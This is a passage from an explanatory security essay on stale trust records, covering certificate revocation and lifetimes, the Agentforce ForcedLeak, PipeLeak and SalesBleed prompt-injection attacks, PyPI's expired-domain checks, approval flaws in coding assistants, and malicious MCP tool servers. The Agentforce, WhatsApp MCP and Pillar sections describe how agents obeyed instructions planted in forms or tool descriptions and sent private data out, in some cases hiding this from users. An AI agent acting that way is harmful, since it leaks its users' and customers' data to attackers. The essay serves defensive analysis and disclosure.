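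Mozilla argues that only a complete list is safe, because nobody can reliably pick out the revocations that matter for security. About half give no reason. CRLite also sped up browsing, cutting the median time to set up a secure connection from 56 to 40 milliseconds as it took over 80% of Firefox's revocation checks. Mozilla then announced that Firefox 142 would stop using OCSP for domain-validated certificates, a common type that requires only proof of control over a domain.

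Meanwhile, CAs were giving up on live checks. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit CA that issues free certificates automatically, switched off its OCSP service on 6 August 2025. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) gives privacy as the main reason. Even if a CA chose not to record the queries, it might record them by accident or under a court order. The service was also expensive to run, handling about 340 billion queries a month at its peak. Let's Encrypt now publishes revocations only as lists.

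Let's Encrypt's decision to end OCSP also ended must-staple for its customers, because stapling requires an OCSP response. Let's Encrypt had noted that very few of them used must-staple, and it began refusing requests for such certificates in May 2025. Google's CA planned to follow but moved its date to 1 May 2026 to give customers more time, according to Google Trust Services' *October 2025* (2025).

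A browser can now learn that a Let's Encrypt certificate has been revoked only from the lists or a summary of them. If it reads neither, only the certificate's expiry date protects its users.

### Shorter lifetimes

A certificate's expiry date is inside the certificate, so a browser can enforce it without receiving any message, and an attacker on the network has nothing to block. This advantage over revocation was a central argument in the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), which set a schedule for shortening certificate lifetimes. The Forum is a voluntary body of CAs and browser makers that agrees the rules for public certificates. Ma had presented the findings on stale certificates to the Forum six months before the vote, in slides also titled *Stale TLS Certificates* (2024).

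The ballot passed in April 2025. Twenty-five CAs and all four browser makers (Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla) voted for it, and five CAs abstained. PostQuantum's *SC081v3 and the 47‑Day Certificate Era* (2025) gives the schedule for the maximum certificate lifetime, which fell from 398 to 200 days on 15 March 2026 and will fall to 100 days on 15 March 2027 and 47 days on 15 March 2029.

In December 2026 the 200-day limit applies to new certificates, but it does not shorten old ones. A certificate issued for the full 398 days on 14 March 2026 will remain valid until mid-April 2027. Some CAs issue certificates with much shorter lifetimes than the rules require. Let's Encrypt's standard certificates last 90 days, which it plans to reduce to 45, and it also offers certificates lasting about six days on request.

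A certificate stays stale longest when it becomes false on the day of issue and nobody revokes it. The third column below adds how long the CA may rely on an earlier domain check. The ballot also cuts that time, from 398 days to 10 by 2029, and the last row assumes the 2029 rule.

| Certificate lifetime | Longest stale period | Longest time from domain check to expiry | Renewals per year |
|---|---|---|---|
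| 398 days | 398 days | 796 days | about 1 |
| 47 days | 47 days | 57 days | about 8 |
| 6 days | 6 days | 16 days | about 61 |

Ma and colleagues estimated the effect of shorter lifetimes by giving the stale certificates they had found earlier expiry dates. A 90-day limit would have cut the total number of days on which somebody held a stale certificate by 75% to 87%, depending on the cause, and a 45-day limit would have cut it by 90% to 98%.

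The number of certificates that went stale fell by less. A 90-day limit would have prevented at most 56% of the stale certificates that resulted from a domain changing hands, and only 1% of those that resulted from a stolen key. Nearly all stolen keys were reported within 90 days of the certificate's issue, when a 90-day certificate would still have been valid. In those cases, a shorter lifetime helps by ending the danger sooner.

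That benefit disappears if the owner renews the certificate with the same key. Zhang and colleagues found that up to 53% of replacement certificates in the months around Heartbleed reused the old key. A thief who holds the key can use each new certificate, however short its lifetime, much as ghost domains survived by renewing their own cached records. A former domain owner, however, can renew only while the CA can reuse its earlier evidence of control, because they can't prove control of the domain again.

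Shorter lifetimes and better revocation also support each other. Six days is a long time if an attacker is already using a stolen key, but CRLite can deliver a revocation within about a day. A revocation has to stay on the list only until the certificate expires, so Mozilla expects shorter lifetimes to reduce the data Firefox must download.

### Objections to short certificates

The simplest objection to shorter certificate lifetimes is that not everyone can automate renewal. TWCA, a Taiwanese CA that abstained in the vote, thought cutting the maximum from 100 to 47 days was too drastic. In a statement quoted in AppViewX's *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days*, it warned that some sites might return to unencrypted HTTP. That is tempting because browsers show a fairly discreet warning for an HTTP site and a much more alarming one for an expired certificate.

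The Forum replies that the rules already oblige CAs to revoke some faulty certificates within 24 hours, so a site that can't replace its certificate within a day is already at risk of an outage. The Forum admits that many operators have never met this expectation, and it spread the reductions over several years partly so it could change course if problems emerged. That seems a fair answer for ordinary websites, but it is less reassuring for a hospital or factory with old equipment on which new certificates can only be installed by hand.

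Browsers fail closed on expired certificates, so missed renewals already cause outages, and more frequent renewals create more chances to miss one. Suppose an operator who renews by hand forgets one time in a hundred. The chance of at least one lapse in a year is then 1% with one renewal, about 8% with eight, and about 46% with 61. Nobody could sensibly renew six-day certificates by hand, and supporters of the schedule regard the push towards automation as one of its benefits.

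However, automation also creates a problem. Ma and colleagues point out that a person about to sell a domain or leave a hosting company would probably not bother to renew the certificate. Unattended software will renew it, leaving the seller with a fresh certificate for a domain the buyer now owns.

Short-lived certificates also make websites more dependent on their CAs. A site that renews a six-day certificate every three days will go offline if its CA is unavailable for more than three days. An operator who renews a 47-day certificate 15 days before expiry would have two weeks to find another CA. Operators can reduce the risk by setting up a second CA in advance, though few small sites will probably do this.

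This dependence on the CA is milder than the one browser makers rejected when they chose not to block sites whenever an OCSP check got no answer. Under that rule, a browser with no recent answer stored would have had to reach the CA's server, so an outage of minutes could have blocked visitors. A site with a six-day certificate needs the CA only once every few days, about as often as a must-staple site needed a fresh staple.

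## Salesforce Agentforce: an expired domain left on an allowlist

Unlike a certificate, an allowlist entry usually has no expiry date, so it can stay in force indefinitely after a domain changes owner. In 2025 Noma Security, which sells protection for AI agents, found that Salesforce's allowlist still included my-salesforce-cms.com, a domain whose registration had lapsed. Noma's researchers bought the domain for $5 and used it to show that an outsider could extract customer records from a Salesforce AI agent. They disclosed the attack on 25 September 2025 under the name ForcedLeak. The Hacker News (2025) reports a severity score of 9.4 out of 10.

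### How a sales form reached the agent

Salesforce makes customer relationship management (CRM) software, which companies use to store their contacts, deals and correspondence. Agentforce is its platform for building AI agents that work with those records. An optional feature called Web-to-Lead puts a form on a company's website and saves what a visitor types as a "lead", a record of a possible customer. Anyone on the internet can therefore write text that an agent may later read.

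Noma's report, which Nytro reposted as *ForcedLeak* (2025), describes a prompt injection stored in the database. A visitor submits the form with instructions for the agent in its text. Perhaps weeks later, an employee asks the agent to look at that lead and answer its questions. The agent follows the visitor's instructions as well as the employee's. It looks up the email addresses of other leads and adds an image to its reply. The image's web address contains those email addresses, so a browser that tries to load the image sends them to whoever runs the server.

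The software developer Simon Willison called this a classic case of the "lethal trifecta", his term for an agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to send information out (Willison, 2025). An agent that handles sales enquiries can hardly do without the first two, so its security depends heavily on controlling the third.

### The safeguards along the way

The form did little to stop the attack. Its name, company and email fields held only 40 to 80 characters, too few for useful instructions, but the description field held 42,000. Noma lists poor screening of this text among the weaknesses it found.

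The agent's instructions might also have confined it to sales work. To test this, the researchers asked it what color red and yellow make, and it answered "orange". This shows that the agent would answer questions unrelated to sales, but it is weak evidence about the theft, because a request for leads' email addresses is about sales and a stricter topic limit might have let it through. Restricting the agent's access to the one lead the employee had asked about would have been more useful, since the agent could also read the others.

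The employee had little chance to notice anything, because the request was ordinary and a browser normally loads an image as soon as it displays the reply.

The last safeguard was a Content Security Policy (CSP), which a website sends to the browser to list the domains from which its pages may load images and other material. The browser blocks an image if the domain in its address isn't on the list, but it doesn't check what data the rest of the address contains or who owns the domain. Because my-salesforce-cms.com was on the list, the browser sent the request with the email addresses in it.

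Noma wrote that without this step the theft "would have been impossible". The earlier safeguards had failed for unrelated reasons, but the allowlist entry exempted the attacker from the one check that would otherwise have worked. DNS and certificates did not stop the theft either, because both work normally for whoever currently owns the domain.

The allowlist entry was a stale record. Salesforce had trusted the domain name because it controlled the domain at the time. Domain registrations expire unless renewed, but the allowlist entry had no expiry date, so it stayed in force after the registration ended.

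### Was the lapsed domain really necessary?

Noma's claim that the theft would otherwise have been impossible may go too far. The policy in Nytro's copy of the report has 22 entries for image sources, covering 20 domains. Most belong to Salesforce or to Slack, the messaging service it owns. But one entry allows every address under amazonaws.com, where Amazon rents servers and storage to the public, and another allows all of cloudinary.com, an image-hosting service.

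It seems an attacker could have rented space under one of these domains and received the data there, though Noma's report doesn't describe an attempt, and some obstacle might have prevented it. These entries had a different fault from the lapsed one. They were current, and Amazon still owned its domain, but when many customers share a domain, its name reveals little about who runs a particular server within it. For the same reason, the security company PromptArmor advises Salesforce administrators to avoid wildcard entries, which admit every address under a domain, for any site that hosts material from its users.

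Even a narrower allowlist entry can fail while the trusted domain's rightful owner still controls it. The Cloud Security Alliance describes a 2026 attack on Microsoft's Copilot assistant in which one such domain relayed private data to an attacker.

### A demonstration, with no known theft

Researchers demonstrated ForcedLeak, and neither Noma nor Salesforce reported that anyone had used it to steal real data. The lack of reports is only mildly reassuring, because an attack through a trusted Salesforce domain had a good chance of going unnoticed, according to SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft*. Anyone reviewing network traffic would have seen a request for an image from an address that looked like Salesforce's own.

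Noma also advised customers to search their existing leads for suspicious text. A planted instruction has no effect until someone asks the agent about that lead, so one submitted before the fix could still expose data later if the attacker found another way to send it out.

### Six weeks to a repair

Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025, and Salesforce acknowledged it three days later. On 8 September, Salesforce began enforcing a list of "Trusted URLs" for Agentforce and its Einstein AI services (Martin, 2025, *Agentforce Web-to-Lead Vulnerability Exposed*). Salesforce also regained control of the expired domain.

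In the meantime, Salesforce had changed some agent actions to require a person's confirmation. Salesforce's *Security Advisories* records two such changes, on 14 and 25 August, and describes both as proactive measures against prompt injection. The page has no entry for ForcedLeak, and none for September 2025. A customer who relied on it would have learned about the new confirmations, but not that an outsider had been able to buy a domain on the allowlist.

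Recovering the domain closed the hole Noma had used. The Trusted URLs list goes further because it also applies to links an agent produces. In the alert that The Hacker News quotes, Salesforce calls it a "defense-in-depth control" for use after an injection has succeeded.

The new list still matches domains by name. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* explains that each customer's administrators must add the outside domains their agents need, or the agents' links to those domains will stop working. Administrators therefore have a strong reason to add domains but no similar reason to remove them, since an unused domain causes no visible problem by staying on the list.

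Noma says the new controls ensure that Salesforce's trusted domains are properly maintained. The public descriptions explain how the software checks a link against the list, but not how anyone would find out that a listed domain had lapsed. Suppose, as an invented example, that each of 20 domains has a 1% chance per year of lapsing without anyone noticing. The chance of at least one lapse in a year is then

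1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 0.18

or 18%. Moving the work to customers does limit the damage from any one mistake. A bad entry in Salesforce's own policy could expose every company that used Agentforce with Web-to-Lead, while a bad entry on one company's list exposes only that company. But there are now many more lists to maintain, and many of the people maintaining them will have less time and expertise than Salesforce's engineers.

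### What got past the new list

In April 2026 another security company, Capsule Security, showed that Agentforce could leak data without using a domain on the allowlist. CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) describes the finding alongside a similar one in Microsoft's Copilot Studio. The Agentforce attack, which Capsule named PipeLeak, again began with text in a public lead form, but this time the agent emailed the data out with a tool it was authorized to use. The Trusted URLs list didn't stop this because it governs web addresses. Capsule's chief executive, Naor Paz, said the researchers had found no limit on how much CRM data the agent would send.

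A list of approved recipients suits a sales agent poorly, because its work includes replying to new leads at whatever email address they typed into the form. An attacker can enter their own address. Limiting which records the agent can read while it handles a stranger's message would be more effective, and it would also have helped against ForcedLeak.

According to Claw Times, Salesforce replied that it had fixed the specific scenario Capsule described and that email actions now required human confirmation by default. In its August 2025 advisories, Salesforce had already promised confirmation for all standard actions, but the ten it named, such as cancelling an order or resetting a password, did not include sending email. Paz objected that an agent that needs approval for every operation isn't really an agent. A more practical worry is that people approve too much. Most of Anthropic's paid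 testers approved a dangerous command when they encountered one.

PipeLeak was also the work of researchers. An AI-written entry in the OECD's AI incident database, *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce AI* (2026), classifies the two findings as an incident with realised harm, apparently counting the researchers' tests as real thefts.

A third set of weaknesses followed in September 2026. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) reports that "SalesBleed" let attackers extract CRM data through DNS. The attacker gets the victim's software to look up a domain name that contains the stolen data. The query carries that data to the name server for the attacker's domain, even if the software never loads a page from that address. According to *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性* (三村, 2026), Zenity Labs, which published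 the findings, had again started from Web-to-Lead, and the attack needed no click from the user. It could also make Agentforce post phishing messages in Slack. Salesforce has fixed these weaknesses as well.

The two later attacks show that cleaning up the allowlist left the rest of the original attack largely intact. Outsiders could still get instructions to the agent, and the agent could still read far more than it needed. Neither attack depended on a lapsed domain, so they are not evidence that Salesforce let another one expire.

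### How PyPI watches for lapsed domains

The Python Package Index (PyPI), from which programmers download shared Python code, has a partial way to detect the next lapse. Its trust record is the "verified" mark on a user's email address, which the user gets by clicking a link in a message. PyPI then treats the address as strong evidence of who owns the account. But if the address's domain later expires, a stranger can buy it, set up a mail server and ask PyPI for a password reset. The stranger can then take over the account and publish harmful code under a name that programmers already trust.

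In 2022 an unidentified attacker bought the expired domain behind a package called ctx and used it to distribute malware, according to TechRadar's *PyPl is blocking hundreds of expired domains to halt malware attacks*. PyPI now requires a second login factor, which gives some protection, but accounts with no activity since the start of 2024 may not have one.

PyPI's *Preventing Domain Resurrection Attacks* (2025) describes the remedy. After a first bulk check in April 2025, PyPI began to monitor the status of the domains in its users' email addresses. After a domain expires, the owner typically has up to 45 days to renew at the normal price, then a 30-day "redemption period" in which renewal costs much more, and the registry releases the name five days after that. When a domain enters the redemption period, PyPI marks the email addresses that use it as unverified and stops sending password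 resets to them.

PyPI must act before someone else can register an expired domain. About 35 days pass between the start of redemption and the domain's release. The announcement mentions both a 30-day interval between queries and a daily check for changes. Checking every 30 days would detect a typical lapse at least five days before a stranger could register the domain, and checking daily would detect it about a month before.

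Between early June 2025 and the announcement on 18 August, PyPI withdrew the mark from more than 1,800 addresses, about 1,500 in the first batch. These figures count expired domains, not attacks, and most of the owners had probably just stopped paying for domains they no longer wanted. An owner who pays late also loses the mark, so PyPI advises anyone whose only address is on a personal domain to add a second one from a large provider such as Gmail.

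The same check would also work for an allowlist. Salesforce's image policy covered only 20 domains. The expired one, my-salesforce-cms.com, would normally have gone through a redemption period before Noma could buy it, so a monthly status query could have warned Salesforce in time to renew the domain or delete the entry.

PyPI's method does not, however, detect a domain that changes owners without expiring, because PyPI assumes that both parties agreed to the transfer. They may well have, but a company that put a supplier's domain on its allowlist had no part in that agreement and may not want to trust the buyer. The method also would not flag amazonaws.com, because a stranger can rent a server there while Amazon's registration remains valid.

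## Coding assistants: approvals tied to a name or a folder

PyPI can watch a domain for signs that it is about to lapse, but the files in a shared software project are harder to watch because many people edit them every day. A coding assistant may run commands it finds in those files. Most assistants ask the user for permission once and save the answer.

### What a project's files can start

A coding assistant is an AI agent that edits a programmer's files and runs commands on their computer. Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI run in a terminal, while Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent. Programmers usually keep a project in a repository, a shared folder with a history of every change. Each saved change is called a commit, and team members regularly pull one another's commits onto their own machines.

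Some files in the repository configure the assistant. One of them lists tool servers, and teams share it so that everyone gets the same tools. A tool server can run on a remote machine or as a program on the programmer's own computer, and the entry for a local server consists mainly of a name and the command that starts it. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* lists other settings that come with a project, such as hooks (commands the assistant runs at set moments, like the start of a session), instructions that go straight into the model's prompt, and lists of tools that need no approval.

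Commands in these files run with the programmer's own permissions, so they can reach source code, passwords and the keys to a company's servers. They can also run before the user types anything. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) describes a test in which Codex started a project's tool server as soon as the project opened. The model hadn't proposed any action, so the usual approval prompts never appeared. A classifier like the one in Claude Code's auto mode probably wouldn't catch such a command, because it reviews what the model proposes to do.

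The main safeguard left is the approval prompt the assistant shows before it first uses the folder or the server. The software saves the answer, because asking at every start would mean asking several times a day about a file that hadn't changed. This saved answer is a trust record, and how well it protects the user depends heavily on what the software attaches it to.

### Cursor and the name that stayed the same

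Cursor tied its approvals to the tool server's name. In *CVE-2025-54136*, Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) of the security company Check Point showed how an attacker could exploit this. The title is the flaw's number in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

Suppose a team has approved a server named "test-runner". Anyone who can edit the settings file can keep that name and replace the command behind it. When a colleague next pulls the changes and opens the project, Cursor runs the new command without asking for approval, because the name is already approved. It runs the command again every time the project opens, so the attacker keeps regaining access. An attacker could also add a harmless server, wait for colleagues to approve it, and then swap the command.

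The approval was genuine, and it was correct for the original command. But the name did not determine what would run.

The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* (2025) gives the flaw a severity score of 7.2 out of 10. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-54136* (2025), it affected versions up to 1.2.4, and an attacker first needed either permission to change a branch of the repository that the victim was using or a way to edit files on the victim's machine. An outsider would have had to steal a team member's account or get a change accepted, whereas anyone on the internet could fill in the web form that began the Agentforce attack.

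Check Point reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July. Charikov and colleagues tested that version and found that any change to a server's entry, even an added space, now triggers a new prompt that the user must accept before the change takes effect. Some of these prompts will be unnecessary, but Cursor no longer has to determine which changes are dangerous. Cursor described the vulnerability in a separate advisory but did not mention it in the release notes, so users who read only the notes had no particular reason to update quickly.

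### Three reports about trusted folders

In February 2026 Mindgard, which sells AI security, reported a similar weakness in Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. Users of these tools choose whether to trust a folder when they first open it. Once they had trusted it, each tool loaded later changes to the project's settings, including a new command for a tool server, without another prompt. Mindgard found nine more attack routes of this kind in Claude Code alone. Some let an attacker run commands, and others allowed data theft or prompt injection.

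The three vendors did not dispute the behaviour but declined to treat it as a vulnerability. Anthropic closed its report as "Informative", OpenAI as "Informational" with the lowest priority, and Google as "Won't Fix – Intended Behavior".

Mindgard's account of the exchange gives their reasons. Anthropic replied that trusting a workspace means trusting the repository's contents as they change, and that users should rely on ordinary safeguards such as code review, in which a colleague reads a change before the team accepts it. OpenAI also pointed out that the user had already trusted the repository. It added that new prompts after every change could tire users, especially if several developer tools did the same. Google replied that the design was intentional.

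The vendors' position is stronger than Mindgard acknowledges. A programmer who pulls a colleague's changes will normally run the project soon afterwards. An attacker who can edit the settings file can usually edit the program or its tests too, and no assistant asks the user to approve those line by line. On this view, editing the settings file gives the attacker little extra power.

Changing a tool server does give attackers better timing, though. A careful programmer can read new code before running it, or run it on an isolated machine, but a changed tool server starts when the assistant opens. If a programmer fetches a proposed change into a trusted folder and opens the assistant to help review it, the new settings take effect before the review begins, which undermines the vendors' main safeguard.

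### Mindgard's replies

Mindgard's first objection is that users don't know what they are agreeing to. They see a question about the current files, with no mention of future commits by future contributors. What the dialog shows varies by product and version. According to Adversa AI's *TrustFall*, Claude Code's dialog once warned about tool servers in a copied repository and offered a way to decline them, but version 2.1 dropped the warning. (Adversa also sells AI security.) Gemini CLI's dialog is much more informative. According to Google's *Trusted Folders*, it lists the project's tool servers, hooks and other settings and flags dangerous ones, such as settings that switch off the sandbox. However, the list covers only what the folder contains when the dialog appears.

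Mindgard also argues that a folder's contributors can change after the user approves it. A contractor who joins in July benefits from an approval given in January, as does a thief who steals a team member's credentials in March. The user can't limit the approval to particular contributors or dates. This seems to be Mindgard's strongest point, because the user never had a chance to consider these people.

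Mindgard doubts that a code reviewer would notice one changed word in a settings file among forty changed files, especially if the reviewer didn't know that the word determines which program starts. Some changes never reach a reviewer. Datadog Security Labs mentions three malicious packages on npm, a public collection of JavaScript code, that installed Claude Code hooks on programmers' machines, where the hooks ran whenever someone reopened the affected project. The packages must already have run code on the machine to install the hooks, so trust in the folder didn't give the attackers their initial access, but it could have helped them keep it.

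Mindgard responds to the concern about prompt fatigue by arguing that these settings rarely change. It expects most users to see no such prompts in an ordinary week and one when somebody else edits the file, but it gives no measurements. It also notes that Microsoft's editor VS Code, like Cursor, asks users to confirm a tool server again after its configuration changes.

A trust dialog that appears once per folder can make people pause before trusting a stranger's project, even if the software ignores later changes. That pause can help against attacks like the campaign Microsoft described and Datadog Security Labs recounts, in which fake recruiters persuaded programmers to download and trust malicious projects. Some object that making users responsible gets things backwards, since people who checked every settings file on every pull would not need the dialog, but this goes too far because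 it overlooks the value of that first warning.

Check Point and Mindgard demonstrated the swap themselves, and neither reported any victims.

### Attaching approval to the contents

Mindgard proposes storing a hash of the approved files. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a short number, and in practice two different files never produce the same one. The assistant would work as follows:

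1. When the user approves a folder, it computes a hash of each settings file and of any script those files refer to, and stores the hashes with the approval.
2. At the start of each session, it computes the hashes again.
3. If one differs, it pauses, shows the old and new versions and who made the change, and asks again.
4. If the user agrees, it saves the new hash. If not, it refuses to start the affected program.

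Storing a hash of each approved file ties the approval to the exact content the user saw, so a later change no longer matches the record. The hashes have to be stored outside the project, or a commit could change a file and its hash together. They would also do little against an attacker who can edit any file on the victim's machine, because that attacker could edit the hashes too. The contributor's name would be a weak clue if the attacker were using a colleague's stolen account.

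OpenAI has since adopted part of this idea. According to Datadog Security Labs, Codex began hashing hooks in version 0.129.0. OpenAI's *Hooks* explains that Codex skips a new or changed hook until the user reviews its exact definition. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* lists settings that Codex now ignores if they come from a project's files. The list includes three of the five settings Mindgard had named as risky, but omits the two that control the sandbox and when Codex asks for approval.

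According to Google's *Gemini CLI hooks*, Gemini CLI also treats a hook as new and untrusted if its name or command has changed. But neither company appears to have extended this protection to tool servers. Datadog Security Labs found in August 2026 that Codex still started a project's tool servers once the user had trusted the folder, and Google's documentation from the same month describes a single trust prompt per folder. It also describes folder trust as off by default, so a user who has never enabled it doesn't get even that prompt.

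Claude Code asks users to approve a project's tool servers separately from trusting its folder. A researcher who publishes as felixbillieres found that it saved only the server's name, the same mistake Cursor originally made, and did not ask again after the command changed. Anthropic's documentation from November 2026 explains how to approve these servers and reset the approvals, but does not mention a new prompt after a change. It also says that a project's own settings cannot approve its servers until the user trusts the folder, which implies that they can afterwards. If so, a later commit could both add a server and approve it.

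| Product | What the approval is attached to | New prompt after a change? |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor editor, tool servers | the server's whole entry | yes |
| VS Code, tool servers | the server's configuration | yes |
| Codex, hooks | a hash of the hook's definition | yes |
| Codex, tool servers | the folder | no |
| Gemini CLI, hooks | the hook's name and command | yes |
| Gemini CLI, tool servers | the folder | no |
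| Claude Code, tool servers | the server's name | none documented |

Cursor sets a less consistent example than Mindgard suggests. Adversa AI reported in May 2026 that the command-line versions of Cursor, Claude Code, Gemini and GitHub Copilot all started a project's tool servers as soon as the user trusted the folder.

When another program runs Claude Code, nobody is there to answer a prompt, so Claude Code loads the project's tool servers without asking. Gemini CLI used to trust folders automatically in such runs, according to a Google advisory reproduced in Miggo's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g*. Now, if folder trust is switched on, Gemini CLI stops with an error in an untrusted folder unless the operator has told it to skip the check. These defaults matter most to projects that use an agent to review changes from strangers.

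### Whether people would read the prompt

The available evidence supports part of OpenAI's argument about fatigue. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the commands are probably harmless. The experiment with paid testers is stronger evidence, because refusals became rarer as sessions went on even though the command was clearly dangerous. Users also avoid the prompts altogether. About 62% have used a mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

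All of this concerns prompts for individual actions, which are far more frequent than prompts about changed settings would be. A hypothetical programmer who answers 100 permission prompts a day for 220 working days answers 22,000 a year. If each of their five projects changes its settings once a month, a prompt for every change would add 60 a year, an increase of less than 0.3%. OpenAI's concern about overlapping tools is fair, but even four tools prompting separately would add only about 1%.

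The fatigue argument has also weakened since February. According to Anthropic, Claude Code now usually starts in auto mode, and many users therefore see few routine prompts. A prompt about a changed tool server would stand out more than it did when users saw many others.

People seem to respond differently to less routine questions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission prompts. The higher rate suggests that users read the plans, but it doesn't measure how well they spot attacks, because a user may reject a plan simply to have the work done another way.

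A prompt on every change would still miss many attacks. It would appear at the start of a session, when the paid testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands. At that rate, about five out of six programmers would approve the attacker's change. The real refusal rate could be lower, because an attacker would try to make the new command look ordinary, or higher, because the prompt would be unusual and would show exactly what had changed.

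Even a weak check becomes more useful when a whole team sees it. If ten programmers each have a 17% chance of refusing, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one refuses is

1 − 0.83^10 ≈ 0.84

or 84%. That person could warn the others, though some would already have run the command. The true figure is probably lower, since a change that fools one programmer is likely to fool the next. With approval attached to the folder, none of the ten would see a question.

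Prompting the user before every action can't replace asking again when a file changes, because the tool server starts before the agent has taken any action. Frequent prompts also tire users, who then pay less attention to them. For the few files that can start a program, asking only after a change is better, and OpenAI and Google already do this for hooks, which suggests that it is practical. It would work less well for instruction files, which a team may edit every week. LangChain's coding agent offers a compromise for hooks. The user can approve either the file's current contents for one session or the whole workspace permanently, as documented in LangChain's *HookTrustScreen*.

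### When the approved command isn't the one that runs

Tying approval to a file's contents doesn't help if the software misreads those contents. In *Coding-Agenten*, Cornelißen (2026) describes five security advisories published between 13 and 16 October 2026 and concludes that in each case the agent checked something other than what finally ran.

Mistral Vibe and Roo Code fit that description best. Both are coding agents that can run commands on an allowlist without asking the user. The agent checks a command's text against the list, then the shell, the program that carries out commands, parses the same text by its own rules. An attacker could write a command that passed the agent's check but made the shell run something else as well. In Roo Code's case, instructions hidden in a project file could trigger this if the user had turned on automatic approval. Nothing had to change between the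 check and the action, because the agent and the shell parsed the same text differently.

Both flaws scored 8.8 out of 10. Mistral released a fix on 12 September, a month before the advisory appeared. Roo Code will not get a fix because its developers abandoned it in May, but people can still install it.

The other three advisories involve different failures. JetBrains' Junie CLI could run code through the tool-server settings of an untrusted project. Z.ai's ZCode connected to every tool server listed in a project without asking, so in Cornelißen's view there was no approval to bypass. JetBrains has fixed its product, but it is unclear whether Z.ai has. The fifth flaw was in Anthropic's Python toolkit for building agents, which passed along session IDs without checking them, so a specially written ID could start a program outside the toolkit's permission system. This affected only applications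 that accepted session IDs from outsiders, and Anthropic fixed it in July.

The two allowlist flaws depended on approvals that covered many commands. *When Consent Outlives Context* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that standing approvals raised the success rate of attacks by up to 35.1 percentage points in a controlled test. The paper also compared what coding agents save when a user allows something permanently. Codex saves the beginning of the command, Gemini CLI the main command without its details, Goose the name of the tool, and OpenCode the exact command. Exact matching leaves less room for misreading but prompts the user more often, because a slightly different command counts as new.

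Even an exact match covers only the text of the command. If the approved command runs a script, somebody can rewrite the script without changing the command. Codex's hash has this gap, according to Datadog Security Labs, because it covers a hook's definition but not the files it refers to. Mindgard's version would include those scripts if they are in the project. But many tool servers are packages that the command downloads from the internet. If the command always fetches the latest version, the publisher can replace the program without changing any file the user approved.

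## Agent tools that turn harmful after earning a good record

Users whose setup always fetches the latest version of a tool server rely on the publisher's past conduct, since they haven't examined the new version. In September 2025, the publisher of postmark-mcp abused that trust. This tool server, distributed on npm, let AI agents send email through Postmark, a commercial mail service. Versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 did only that, but version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a hidden copy of every outgoing message to an address that apparently belonged to the publisher.

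The security company Koi found the line after its monitoring software flagged a change in the package's behaviour. Users had little chance of noticing it, because each email still reached the right person and the agent received the usual report of success. Koi contacted the publisher but got no answer, and the package soon disappeared from npm. That stopped new installations, but installed copies went on forwarding mail, much as resolvers kept using DNS delegations after a registry had deleted them.

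### A two-day record under a borrowed name

Koi warned of tools that behave well for months and then become harmful, but postmark-mcp did so in two days. According to Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025), the first version appeared on 15 September, and version 1.0.18 was out by 17 September. A publisher can release fifteen harmless versions in an afternoon, so the number of clean versions was weak evidence that the tool was safe.

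Users probably relied more on the name. Postmark has a genuine tool server called postmark-mcp, with public code on GitHub, but had never published it on npm, so the name was still available there. The attacker copied the code and took the name. The publisher's history may also have helped. Koi describes the publisher as a software engineer in Paris with a real name and respectable projects, and Snyk counted 31 other packages under the same npm account.

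Nobody knows how much mail the publisher received. Koi reported 1,500 downloads a week, while ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* gives a total of 1,643. The two figures are consistent, since the package existed for about ten days. Koi guessed that a fifth of the weekly downloads were in active use, which would mean 300 organisations and 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. This estimate counts each active download as a separate organisation, but one company's automated builds can download the same package many times.

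PolicyLayer, which sells controls for tool servers, doesn't count the case as a change after approval, because the package was harmful on first installation. That is true for anyone who first installed version 1.0.16 or later, and since the clean versions lasted only two days, it may be true of most victims. But for users who installed an earlier version and then updated, the tool became harmful after they had accepted it.

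### Tool descriptions that change after approval

A tool server can also turn harmful while its code stays the same. Each tool comes with a description that the model reads to learn what the tool does and when to use it. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) pointed out that a server could show an innocent description when asking for the user's approval and send a different one later, which the company called a "rug pull".

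A week later, Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrated such an attack. The agent had two tool servers, a trusted one for WhatsApp messages and an untrusted one that offered a random fact of the day. The user approved the second after seeing a harmless description. The second time that server launched, it supplied a new description containing instructions about how to use the WhatsApp tool. The agent followed them and sent the user's chat history to the attacker. The user's approval had carried over to a description the user had never seen, as with Cursor's approval of a server's name.

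The attack worked even if the agent never called the fact-of-the-day tool, because the agent only had to read the tool's description. Running that server in an isolated environment would therefore not have helped. Cursor asked the user to confirm each WhatsApp message, but its dialog showed only part of a long message, and the visible part looked ordinary.

Real attackers have since tried this. *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) describes a server that Pillar Security found in August 2026. It formatted and summarised text as advertised for the first three calls, then sent the agent new descriptions with instructions to look for passwords and keys and hide this from the user. A reviewer who tried the tool once or twice would have seen nothing wrong. One GitHub account proposed adding the server or its files to 23 unrelated projects within 74 minutes. No project had merged the change when Pillar checked,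 so there is no evidence that the campaign reached anyone through these proposals. As of April 2026, PolicyLayer had also found no named victim of a changed description.

### Skills in agent marketplaces

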